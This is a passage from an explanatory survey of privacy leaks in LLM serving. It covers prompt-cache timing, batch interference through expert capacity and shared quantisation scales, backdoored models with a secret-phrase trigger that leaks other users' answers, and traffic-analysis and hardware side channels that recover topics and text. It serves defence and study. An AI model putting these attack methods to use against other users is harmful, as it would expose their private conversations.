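| Four copies, with requests sent to each in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One copy on an H100, a faster processor | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
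| One copy of a 70-billion-parameter model on two newer processors | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

When the service sends requests to each copy of the model in turn, a single test often reaches a copy that hasn't cached the text. This hinders an attacker, but an honest customer's request is just as likely to miss the cache.

Faster processors can make short texts harder to detect. By default, vLLM processes more tokens per step on faster processors, so a short text has less effect on which step a later request falls into. On one newer processor, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45, even though the equipment was suitable for detecting longer texts.

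Other customers' traffic can interfere too. The observer needs a brief interval in which nobody else's request joins the queue. If requests arrive independently at an average rate of λ per second, the chance that none arrives during an interval of w seconds is

e^(−λw)

For a hypothetical interval of 0.1 seconds, the chance of no interruption is 82% when two requests arrive per second and under 1% when fifty do. The formula understates the observer's success, because in the experiments the observer often reached the right answer despite an interruption. On very busy servers, the main obstacle was memory. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. It was lowest when the cache was nearly full and the server had often discarded the text before the observer tested for it.

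The experiments also covered only detecting a known text, not recovering an unknown one. Sun and Xiao did not measure any commercial service in *Where the Savings Go*, so its results do not show whether customers of large services can affect one another's response times at all.

### Load visibility

Sun and Xiao's *Isonomy* defines load visibility as the advantage a given set of requests provides in determining whether another request is present. Load visibility can be high on a quiet server with a single queue, because a long prompt noticeably delays the requests behind it. In a large service, the same prompt may make no noticeable difference to anyone else.

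Load visibility limits what unrelated requests can reveal about the cache. If adding a request with a hit looks almost the same to other users as adding nothing, and adding the same request with a miss does too, then the hit and the miss must look almost the same as each other. In symbols,

A ≤ Λ(hit) + Λ(miss)

Here A is the advantage in distinguishing a hit from a miss using other requests, and Λ is the load visibility in each case. A customer can estimate both load visibilities without creating a cache hit, and so can test a service even if it doesn't share its cache between accounts.

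In the test, one request carried either a very long prompt or a 64-token one, chosen at random. Sun and Xiao sent other short requests around the same time and checked whether the response times of those requests revealed which prompt had been chosen. The long prompt added more work than a cache hit would normally save, so it should have been easier to detect than a hit.

The researchers ran the test on small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using only their own accounts and random text. The table shows one run per service with prompts of about 98,000 or 131,000 tokens. The upper bounds are at the 95% confidence level, and the noise bound is the level that chance alone could produce with that many trials.

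| Service | Advantage from the request's own response time | Advantage from another request | Upper bound for another request | Noise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 | 0.055–0.072 |
| Google's Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 | 0.055–0.072 |

The long prompt was easy to detect from its own response time but not from the response times of other requests. In the 3,000-trial Anthropic run, the request with the long prompt took about 1.4 seconds longer to return its first token. The typical response time of the other requests differed by about 2 milliseconds, and the uncertainty range included zero. The small negative advantages in the table are also consistent with chance.

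The largest upper bound, 0.037, implies that someone could use another request to distinguish a hit from a miss with an advantage of at most 0.074. This assumes that neither a hit nor a miss sent by the same route would be easier to notice than the long prompt.

### Why the laboratory and commercial results differ

The two sets of results are compatible because the conditions were very different. In the laboratory, the observer's requests waited in the same queue as the hit, few other requests interfered, and the timing was precise enough to tell one step from the next. On a commercial service, the provider decides where each request runs, so an unrelated request may share a machine with the hit only by coincidence.

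Running many copies of a model can greatly reduce an observer's advantage. Suppose a service has 200 copies and assigns requests to them at random. Even if an observer could detect a hit on the right copy with an advantage of 0.98, an unrelated request would reach that copy only once in 200 times on average, so the average advantage would fall to about 0.005.

Commercial response times also varied a lot. When Sun and Xiao sent requests to Anthropic almost simultaneously, the responses came back in nearly random order, and response times typically varied by 100 to 190 milliseconds. A 68-millisecond shift like the one on the laboratory server would be hard to see in a single request even if it occurred. The measurements don't show how much of the difference comes from separate machines and how much from this variation.

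The evidence is weaker for requests that are likely to share a machine. Sun and Xiao also repeated the test with requests that all began with the same cached text. OpenAI says it sends such requests to machines that hold the text. They again found no effect, but with only 196 trials the upper bound for OpenAI was about 0.13. By the same reasoning as before, this allows an advantage of up to 0.26 in detecting a hit.

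In a repeat of the ordinary OpenAI test with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, the longer prompt was barely detectable even from its own response time (an advantage of 0.115), so a failure to detect it from other requests is not very informative.

The test also can't rule out the scheduling effect that PromptPeek exploits. All the requests in a trial matched the cache equally, so longest prefix match would have left them in order of arrival. To find out whether a service prioritizes requests with more cached text, researchers would need to compare requests that match the cache by different amounts.

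Sun and Xiao's results apply only to the models, routes and days they tested. A company running an open model on one or two of its own machines is closer to the laboratory conditions, and would need to measure how visible its load is to users before relying on the results from commercial services.

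## Can requests processed in the same batch affect one another?

Queueing affects when an answer arrives, but not what it contains. Batching could in principle change the contents, because the hardware processes several tenants' tokens in the same pass. If one tenant's data altered the numbers used to compute another's answer, an observer could learn something about that data without measuring response times.

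Requests in the same batch normally shouldn't affect one another. A batch is a table with one row of numbers for each token. A layer multiplies every row by the same weights, and each row's result doesn't depend on the other rows. Attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, combines only tokens from the same request. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) call it essentially impossible for one user's data to affect another's output in a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Some methods of saving computation or memory break this separation, and one of them does so in dense models as well.

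### Rounding and batch size

Hosted models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where they should always choose the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, while 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240.

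A graphics processor divides long sums among its cores, and the fastest way to divide them depends on how many rows the batch has. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a quiet server and a busy one. Software is batch-invariant if a request's results stay exactly the same whatever else is in the batch, and most serving software is not.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". All 1,000 answers were identical when the main operations were replaced with versions whose results don't depend on batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*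 (2025) found that the number and type of graphics processors also affect the answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change the rest of the answer.

These differences alone are not a practical leak. The order of additions depends on the number of tokens in the batch, not on their content, so a question about divorce and an equally long question about taxes would have the same effect on the rounding in another request. At most, the variation roughly indicates how busy the server is.

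Removing it also slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, vLLM took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with its default settings and 42 seconds with batch-invariant operations, which Thinking Machines had done little to optimise.

### Competing for an expert

In a mixture of experts, a component called the router scores how well each token suits each expert. If most tokens went to the same few experts, the others would sit idle, so some developers limit how many tokens an expert can accept from each batch. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula for this limit, the expert capacity:

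capacity = k × C × B × T / n

Here k is the number of experts each token uses, B the number of requests in the batch, T the number of tokens in each request and n the number of experts. C is the slack. At C = 1 the experts have exactly enough room if the router spreads the tokens evenly, and a higher C leaves room for uneven demand.

Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and two requests of two tokens each are processed in the same batch. All four tokens suit this expert best. If the software assigns places in batch order, the first request's tokens take both, and the second request's tokens skip the expert and continue to the next layer. If the second request had been alone, the expert would have processed its tokens, so the answer to the second request can depend on the contents of the first.

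Hayes and colleagues used this dependence to make a model give another user a wrong answer. They tested Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that has eight experts per layer and sends each token to two of them. The victim's request was the sum 1 + 1. The attacker controlled the other seven requests in the batch and their order, and could see the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. By trial and error, the researchers found text that filled all 38 places in one expert and displaced the victim's token. The model's most likely answer then changed from 2 to 1.

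The test favoured the attacker. Before the attack, the model gave the right answer a probability of only 25.9%, against about 20% for the wrong one, so a small disturbance was enough to change which one ranked higher. The attack worked when each expert could take 20% or 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% or more. It also failed when the victim's request came first in the batch. Most importantly, Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so the researchers had to add one, and they confirmed that the attack fails on the unmodified model.

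Yona and colleagues recovered a victim's text by exploiting expert-choice routing, in which each expert selects the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, up to a fixed number. Identical text gets identical scores, so a correct guess at the victim's next token ties with the real one. If the expert has only one place left, the software gives it to whichever token comes first in the batch. The outcome of the tie affects the attacker's own output, which shows whether the guess was right.

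In the experiment, this method recovered 4,833 of 4,838 characters from the 1,000 most common English words, with each character as one token. On average, it took up to about 100 queries to the target model per token. The researchers used only the first two layers of Mixtral, switched them to expert-choice routing and rounded some of the model's numbers to make ties more likely. Each guess was one of only 27 characters. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each request went in the batch and could have the victim's message reprocessed with every guess.

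Extending the method to a complete model would be far harder. The attacker had to work out which experts had processed a token, and the number of possible combinations is

2^(D × N)

for D layers with N experts each. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536 combinations. Mixtral's full 32 layers would give about 10⁷⁷. Yona and colleagues expect more efficient versions, but they describe the attack as infeasible against real systems at present.

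Neither paper identifies a commercial service that uses a vulnerable rule. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers trained and deployed many mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits and order-based assignment. In expert-choice routing, an expert compares all the tokens in a text, so later tokens can affect how earlier ones are treated. This suits chat models less well because the later tokens don't exist yet when the model is writing an answer. Companies rarely publish the routing rules of their closed models, so outsiders can't easily check.

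Hayes and colleagues found that a random batch order or a larger slack stopped their attack, though neither guarantees protection. Removing the limit, or making it as large as the batch, ends the competition for places but can waste computation and memory.

### Sharing a rounding scale

Dense models can also let one request affect another if they use quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the software has to map the model's numbers onto 256 evenly spaced levels. The spacing between levels is the scale:

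scale = (max − min) / 255

Here max and min are the largest and smallest numbers that the software is converting. In static quantisation, developers fix the scale in advance using sample data. In dynamic quantisation, the server calculates it from the numbers in each pass, which usually preserves more accuracy. If the server calculates one scale for the whole batch, that scale depends on every tenant's numbers.

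Suppose one request has the values 0.37 and 1.23 at some layer, and the smallest value in the batch is 0. A neighbour's largest value determines the maximum:

| Neighbour's largest value | Scale | 0.37 becomes | 1.23 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The first request's text is the same in both cases, but the large value in the neighbouring request causes the first request's numbers to be rounded more coarsely. The resulting differences carry through the later layers and can slightly alter the probabilities in the first request's answer. Unlike the differences that Thinking Machines studied, these depend on the neighbouring request's text.

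In *Quantamination* (April 2026), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues tested whether such changes could reveal another user's text. Only the attacker and the victim shared the batch. The attacker knew the model and the quantisation method, and could see the log probability of the most likely token in the attacker's own answer. The researchers compared the observed values with those that candidate tokens for the victim's text would have produced, using a language model to decide which candidates to try first.

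Each combination of model and text was tested in 100 trials, with sequences of up to 20 tokens and a limit of four hours per sequence.

| Model | Parameters | Source of the text | Trials finished in time | Tokens recovered in finished trials | Average candidates tested per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1 million | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories | 1 million | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
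| TinyStories | 1 million | News | 8 | 100% | 7,489 |
| Pythia | 70 million | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The recovery rates of 99.6% to 100% exclude trials that timed out. This makes little difference for the two general-purpose models but a great deal for TinyStories, a model trained only on simple children's stories. All its trials on similar stories finished, but only eight of the 100 on news did, because the model predicted the next words in news poorly. The models are also very small, and the largest has about a sixtieth as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama model used in many of the timing experiments.

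The experiment targeted decode, when the model writes its answer, so the method recovers the answer rather than the prompt. During prefill, the model processes many prompt tokens in the same pass, which makes the effect of any one token harder to isolate. An answer can still repeat private details from the prompt, such as a name or diagnosis.

In a test with image classifiers, the method depended heavily on having the right candidate. When the victim's picture of a handwritten digit was among 10,000 known pictures, Foerster and colleagues identified the exact picture in 58 of 60 trials. When they removed it from the collection, they identified the digit with only 10% to 16% accuracy across the three classifiers, compared with 10% for guessing. An attacker can list every token in a model's vocabulary but not every possible picture.

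### Which settings use a shared scale

The remedy is to calculate a separate scale for each token, so that each token's rounding depends only on its own values. This can also be faster, because the processor doesn't have to find the largest and smallest values across the whole batch. Many serving programs adopted per-token scales for speed and accuracy before anyone demonstrated the privacy problem.

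Foerster and colleagues surveyed the dynamic quantisation options in widely used software. In the table, "default" means the setting an operator gets after turning on that kind of quantisation, not that the program quantises every model.

| Software | Type of quantisation | Scale for the model's intermediate values | Status in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 8-bit floating point, applied when the model loads | Whole batch | Default |
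| SGLang | 8-bit floating point, per-tensor option | Whole batch | Optional |
| ONNX Runtime | 8-bit integer | Whole batch | Default |
| PyTorch | 8-bit, through its standard quantisation tools | Whole batch | Default |
| SGLang | 8-bit integer | Each token | Default |
| vLLM | 8-bit, for models prepared in advance with a separate tool | Each token | Default |
| DeepSpeed | 8-bit integer | Each token | Default |

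The first entry for vLLM in the table was too broad. An earlier release of vLLM already used a separate scale for each token in the model's ordinary (linear) layers if the processor supported a particular fast routine, and one scale for the whole batch otherwise. A comment in the code gives better performance as the reason. An operator with such a processor could therefore select the setting in that entry without making requests share a scale in those layers.

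The options have also become clearer since the survey. As of October 2026, vLLM's *Online Quantization* lists separate schemes by name. The per-tensor scheme normally uses one scale across the batch, but its linear layers use per-token scales on some processors, including NVIDIA's Ada and Hopper generations. Other schemes calculate a scale for each block of 32 or 128 values within a single token. Like per-token scales, these prevent one tenant's request from changing the scales used for another's.

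Mixture-of-experts layers are a possible exception. A June 2026 version of vLLM still requested one dynamic scale for the whole tensor in these layers unless the model used block scaling. The tensor is the array of numbers passed to a layer, and it can include several tenants' tokens. Foerster and colleagues tested only dense language models, so their recovery rates are not direct evidence about these layers.

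ONNX, a standard format for exchanging models, defines its *DynamicQuantizeLinear* operation as producing a single shared scale for its entire input. A server operator who wants a scale for each token has to use a model built with other operations.

### Models with a hidden path between users

The leaks described so far are side effects of efficient design. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a model that someone has deliberately altered to leak. The attacker adds a few operations that copy data from one place in the batch to another. These operations do nothing until a request contains a secret phrase, so the model behaves normally in ordinary tests.

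The hidden path can send the victim's answer to the attacker, or replace it with the answer to the attacker's question. Both attacks work every time the phrase activates the path, because the model is only copying data. Neither gives the attacker the victim's prompt, because the path activates only after the model has processed the prompt.

To obtain the prompt, the attacker can make the model repeat the victim's question before answering it. Küchler and colleagues tested this on three models with two to eight billion parameters. With the alteration in the most effective layer, the models repeated the question in 93%, 100% and 99% of tests, compared with 5% to 8% without it. The success rate depended heavily on the layer and was only 7% for some layers of one model, but an attacker could try them all before releasing the model.

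Such an attacker must be able to change the model before the operator installs it. Küchler and colleagues think code reviews may deter employees of the leading laboratories from making such a change. They see more risk in copies of open models that third parties adapt or convert to another format and then publish. An operator might check that such a copy answers questions well without examining how its operations connect different users' data.

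Confidential computing doesn't necessarily prevent this attack. If a customer accepts the altered model as the approved program, the protected area will run it and return the stolen text in the attacker's own encrypted answer.

### Checking that users' data stay separate

Küchler and colleagues propose examining the model's operations before deployment. Their Batch Isolation Checker applies Goguen and Meseguer's idea of noninterference within a batch, so that each user's output may depend only on that user's input. The program gives each user a number and attaches two labels to every value in the model, the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data could have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, it combines their labels as follows:

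(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

Values that depend only on user 3 have the labels (3, 3), and those that depend only on user 7 have (7, 7). Any calculation that mixes them produces (3, 7). No later operation can make the two labels equal again, so the checker can detect the mixture at the output. Two labels per value are enough because the checker only has to detect whether more than one user influenced the value, not identify which ones. The model's weights have a neutral label that leaves the others unchanged.

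The researchers applied the checker to 1,680 model files in ONNX format from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It proved that 361 kept users' data separate and found leakage in 269. It reached no verdict on the other 1,050, for reasons such as an operation that the checker had no rule for.

All 269 leaks came from DynamicQuantizeLinear, not from a deliberate backdoor. Küchler and colleagues thought this leak might be difficult to exploit. In experiments published the following year, Foerster and colleagues showed that it could be exploited in a batch of two.

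Each analysis took less than 30 minutes, and an operator needs to run it only once for each version of a model. But the proof applies only to the input sizes that the operator checks, and a backdoor could activate at another size. The checker also doesn't cover timing, the software that translates the model for the processor, or how the server handles the KV cache.

### How realistic are these attacks?

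The attacker's request has to be in the same batch as the victim's, so both must be running at the same moment. As with the queue effects, the two requests are also unlikely to reach the same copy of the model in a service that spreads requests over many copies. Yona and colleagues' method needs the victim's message to share a batch with the attacker's requests many times. Foerster and colleagues' method is less demanding, because two requests that share a batch during decode usually stay together until one finishes. Küchler and colleagues say that a backdoor would also be hard to aim at a particular person, but it could collect answers from whoever happened to share the batch.

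Large batches weaken the quantisation leak because only the most extreme values at each layer determine the scale. If every request is equally likely to have the largest value, a victim's request sets the maximum at half of the layers in a batch of two, but at only one layer in 32 in a batch of 32. Foerster and colleagues argue that larger batches would add noise without removing the leak. They also point out that an attacker who controlled every other request in the batch would be in the same position as in a batch of two, but on a busy server some of those requests would normally come from other customers.

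Log probabilities also make it easier for an attacker to detect small numerical changes. Some services provide them, which helps developers measure a model's confidence. Without them, the attacker sees only the chosen words, which often stay the same despite such changes, as in the first 102 tokens of the Feynman answers.

Ordinary variation between runs may also hide the signal. Foerster and colleagues sent the same short prompt 20 times to a commercially hosted Llama model at a temperature of zero, and the log probabilities varied. They did not try to recover anyone's text from a live service.

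Operators shouldn't rely on this variation for protection, because developers have good reasons to remove it. Strict batch invariance would also remove the quantisation leak, but making only the order of additions consistent would leave the leak and reduce the noise that obscures it. The batch-invariant mode in the June 2026 version of vLLM avoids the leak in linear layers by converting the weights to 16 bits if its fast 8-bit routines are unavailable, and leaving the intermediate values unquantised.

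Ilia Shumailov co-wrote all four papers that demonstrate these attacks, so the evidence comes largely from one circle of researchers. The laboratory conditions most resemble those on a small organisation's own server, where a batch may contain only two or three requests and the hardware rarely changes. The operator of such a server can check whether its quantisation setting uses a separate scale for each token and, if not, switch to one that does.

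## What can be learned by watching encrypted traffic or shared hardware?

An observer who shares no cache, queue or batch with the user can still learn about a conversation by recording encrypted traffic, looking for traces of the model's work in shared hardware or measuring the processor's electromagnetic emissions. Researchers have used these signals to recover topics, personal attributes, keywords and sometimes most of a text. They have reconstructed answers most fully, because a model writes its answer one token at a time and each token can leave its own trace.

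### Why encryption doesn't hide length

Encryption barely changes the size of a message. For the encryption that protects most web traffic, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relationship as

encrypted size = original size + C

where C is a small constant. When a service streams an answer, an observer can therefore learn the length of each piece.

Suppose a chatbot has written "You may have" and sends the next word as one token, with 100 bytes of overhead. The message is 103 bytes long if the word is "flu", 104 if it is "gout" and 106 if it is "asthma" or "cancer". The observer can tell flu from gout but not asthma from cancer, although the lengths of the following words may help. The timing of the messages can add information.

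In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky reconstructed text from token lengths in *What Was Your Prompt?* According to McDonald and Bar Or, the method extracted the length of each token from the encrypted messages, then used a language model to write plausible sentences with the same sequence of lengths. Despite the paper's title, the method recovered the model's answers, not users' prompts.

Cloudflare, an internet company that hosts AI models, responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token. Traffic from OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to reach its models, also became harder to interpret. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the API sent two tokens per message in 2023 but later varied the number, so an observer could no longer assume that each message held two.

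### Finding one topic among many conversations

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic without reconstructing any words. They chose the legality of money laundering and wrote 100 versions of the question, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially hosted models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained a classifier to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, then tested it using 20 versions of the question it had not seen.

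Each classifier's score combines precision and recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Message sizes usually mattered more than timing. For Mistral Large, one type of classifier scored 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

Conversations about money laundering are much rarer in real use than in this test, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected what the precision would be with 10,000 other conversations for each one on the topic. The table shows some of the results, all from before the providers made changes.

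| Model and host | Tokens per message | Best score | Precision at 5% recall | Precision at 20% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, Mistral | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus, Alibaba | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Anthropic | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
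| GPT-4o, Microsoft | 1.0 | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite, Amazon | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the classifier caught a fifth of the target conversations. This means only that the test produced no false alarms, and the test was too small to estimate how many there would be among 10,000 conversations. A single false alarm among its about 2,300 unrelated questions would produce the 10.5% reported for Qwen and three other models. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

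The target was also narrow. Every version of the prompt asked roughly whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers probably resembled one another more than answers about money laundering in general would. But the classifiers improved with more training data, and a real observer might see several conversations by the same person.

### Padding, grouping and injected packets

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences and summarised the results for GPT-4o-mini because it resisted them most. Random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% on Microsoft's service. Grouping five tokens into each message lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% on OpenAI's. Injecting fake packets at random moments lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. They simulated the last two defences on recorded traffic.

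Other models benefited more from injected packets, which cut the classifier's score for xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 90.0% to 72.1% when it used only message sizes. Sending tokens in groups of five or more removed most of the risk for most models in that test. But Alibaba's service already sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99% against it, so an operator can't choose a safe group size without testing it.

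A five-point drop can matter more than it appears to when the topic is rare. In the main tests, the attack scored 93.4% against GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft's service, about the same as with padding. Its projected precision was 2.3% at 10% recall, so about 43 of every 44 flagged conversations would be false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or think current techniques are unlikely to put the padded service at practical risk.

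The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft added random-length text to streamed responses, as Cloudflare had done. The paper doesn't describe the changes at xAI and Mistral. Some other providers declined to act, and several never replied.

### Defences that stop halfway

A provider's padding protects only the connection that carries it. Many companies build chatbots on a provider's API, so each answer travels over two connections, from the provider to the company and from the company to the user. If the company's software forwards the answer one token at a time, an observer near the user can again see the length of each token.

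Zhang and colleagues found this weakness when they surveyed seven common ways of deploying a model. The chat websites for GPT, Claude and Gemini combined grouping with padding, and the researchers treated them as protected. The APIs mostly relied on grouping alone. The researchers then tested whether an observer could tell which of ten topics a conversation was about. The topics were either diseases or types of legal clause. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

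| Service | Tokens per message | Medical, lengths and counts | Legal, lengths and counts | Medical, counts only | Legal, counts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chat website | 1 | 98.2% | 92.9% | 73.3% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 1 to 3 | 93.7% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o's API | About 2 | 73.0% | 80.7% | 11.0% | 10.1% |
| Test chatbot built on GPT | 1 | 92.0% | 89.2% | 11.2% | 10.5% |

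"Counts" are the numbers of tokens that arrive together. In the researchers' simulation, padding hid the lengths, and the observer's accuracy was then roughly that shown in the last two columns. By that measure, padding would leave the observer guessing on the GPT services but not on DeepSeek's, where the counts also carry information. DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once, which affects traffic in much the same way as speculative decoding.

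### From topics to whole conversations

Zhang and colleagues then reconstructed prompts and answers. Their observer could use the same application as the victim and had collected thousands of similar conversations along with their traffic. The software found the conversations whose traffic most resembled the victim's and gave them as examples to a language model, which wrote text that fitted the observed lengths.

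The paper reports an average success rate of 95%, but it counts a reconstruction as successful if it is at least 50% similar to the original. The medical prompts were questionnaires with much wording in common, so the examples alone met that threshold. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their average similarity to the victim's prompt was 0.60 in characters and 0.94 in meaning. The finished reconstructions scored 0.64 to 0.70 in characters and 0.94 to 0.96 in meaning, so the success rate is a poor measure of how much of a medical prompt the traffic revealed.

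The legal conversations are better evidence. The examples had an average character similarity of 0.42 to the victim's answers, and reconstruction raised this to 0.90 on DeepSeek's website and 0.86 on the test chatbot. With GPT-4o's API, where each message held about two tokens, it reached only 0.49, and the reconstructed answers were no closer in meaning than the examples. For legal prompts, reconstruction raised similarity in meaning from 0.47 to between 0.54 and 0.58. An observer could recover much of some answers when each message carried one token, but usually got only a rough idea of the prompt.

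### Broad categories and teams of agents

An observer who hasn't prepared for a particular topic may still learn what kind of help a user wants. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* divides prompts into six categories, including summaries, programming and mathematics. From the answer's traffic alone, an observer could identify the category of an unfamiliar prompt 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Programming and mathematics were the easiest to confuse, perhaps because both often produce answers with several steps.

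The researchers could identify a prompt's category from the size of the encrypted request 51.7% of the time, mostly because prompts in different categories had different lengths. All these tests used only 60 prompts and ran on the researchers' own server, with models of 3 to 15 billion parameters.

They also recorded the traffic of AI agents working together on ten kinds of task, such as fixing software or analysing a contract. A classifier identified the task about 86% of the time from the whole team's traffic, and 66.5% or 78% of the time from one agent's traffic, depending on how the team was organised. Padding the traffic to disguise its size wouldn't fully hide the task, because the timing and order of the agents' calls were enough to identify it more than half the time. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised differently from those it was tested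 on.

### Traces in shared hardware

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These processors didn't clear a small working memory between programs, so one program could read data that another had left there. The researchers used this data to reconstruct a language model's answers. The observer had to be able to run a program on the same graphics processor.

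Other hardware leaks reveal which memory a program has used, but not what that memory contains. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which is separate from the KV cache. When programs share this cache, one program's data can push out another's. The second program then takes longer to load its data, which suggests what part of memory the first one used. Performance counters, which help developers tune software, can also show how much work a processor has done.

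These signals reveal text only if different text makes the model use the hardware differently. A dense model's main calculations therefore reveal little, but a mixture-of-experts model can reveal more because its choice of experts depends on the token.

### Which experts a prompt uses

Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, studied this in several open models. One of them, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, has 64 experts per layer and sends each token to six of them, so a single layer allows about 75 million combinations. During decode, the choice of experts can almost identify the token. During prefill, an observer learns only how many of the prompt's tokens went to each expert, so prompts are harder to recover word for word than answers.

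For prompts, Ding and colleagues tried to recover one attribute, the illness in a synthetic health record, from 116 possibilities. Random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. An AI model wrote the free-text prompts from the records, and the other prompts put the same details in a fixed template.

| Model | Experts per layer | Free text, short | Free text, long | Template, short | Template, long | Unfamiliar template |
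|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Lite | 64 | 56.5% | 68.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 16.6% |

Models with many specialised experts leaked far more than TinyMixtral, which has four. With short free text, DeepSeek's expert loads also revealed the patient's gender 81% of the time. They revealed blood type about 46% of the time and decade of age about as often, each from eight options.

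To get the figures in the table, the researchers added code to the model to record the exact load on each expert. They then repeated one test using only hardware signals and identified the illness 99.8% of the time on both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor. That test used short templates, so it doesn't show how well the hardware signals would work on free text.

Ding and colleagues also reconstructed answers, recovering 92.8% of tokens from an ordinary processor and 82.5% from a graphics processor. Many mistakes were harmless, such as "home" for "house". But in the published examples, which used exact expert data, some errors changed a name or a fact, such as 1999 becoming 1989 in an answer about the chip company NVIDIA.

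The observer's program needed access to the model's software library, and it had to either run on the same processor core or have permission to read the graphics processor's performance counters. The method for inferring answers was also less accurate when other programs were active. With three more programs running the same model, the share of experts identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the ordinary processor and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the graphics processor.

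All the tests used a single machine. A large service may spread its experts over many machines and process many users' prompts in one batch, which would mix the expert loads from different prompts. Ding and colleagues left distributed systems to future work.

### Turning tokens back into words

Dense models can also leak when software converts their output into text. A model produces each token as a number, and the software looks up the corresponding letters in a table. Different tokens use different parts of the table, which usually stays in the same place in memory until the program restarts.

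Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026), in *Detokenization Leaks*, recovered answers from traces of these lookups in the processor's cache. Their method relies on an idea similar to that of the token-length method, which two of them, Weiss and Mirsky, had worked on. Each lookup is ambiguous because the observer can tell apart only 64 sections of the cache. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, an average of 2,000 tokens share each section, and a single trace identified the right token less than 1% of the time. The researchers therefore used a language model to find text that fitted the whole sequence.

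The tests covered two models, two widely used software libraries and two computers. Across these combinations, an AI judge rated 57% to 87% of reconstructed general answers, and 60% to 93% of medical ones, as matching the originals in meaning. Its matching was sometimes loose. For example, it accepted a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome, because both went on to discuss "common symptoms, such as fatigue, sleep problems".

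Most of these tests also combined measured traces with existing texts instead of recording complete live answers. In a live test with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, Weiss and colleagues recovered the meaning of an answer's opening in 30% of cases, compared with 62% under controlled conditions. On a newer Intel processor, the rate for openings was 38% with one model and 32% with the other.

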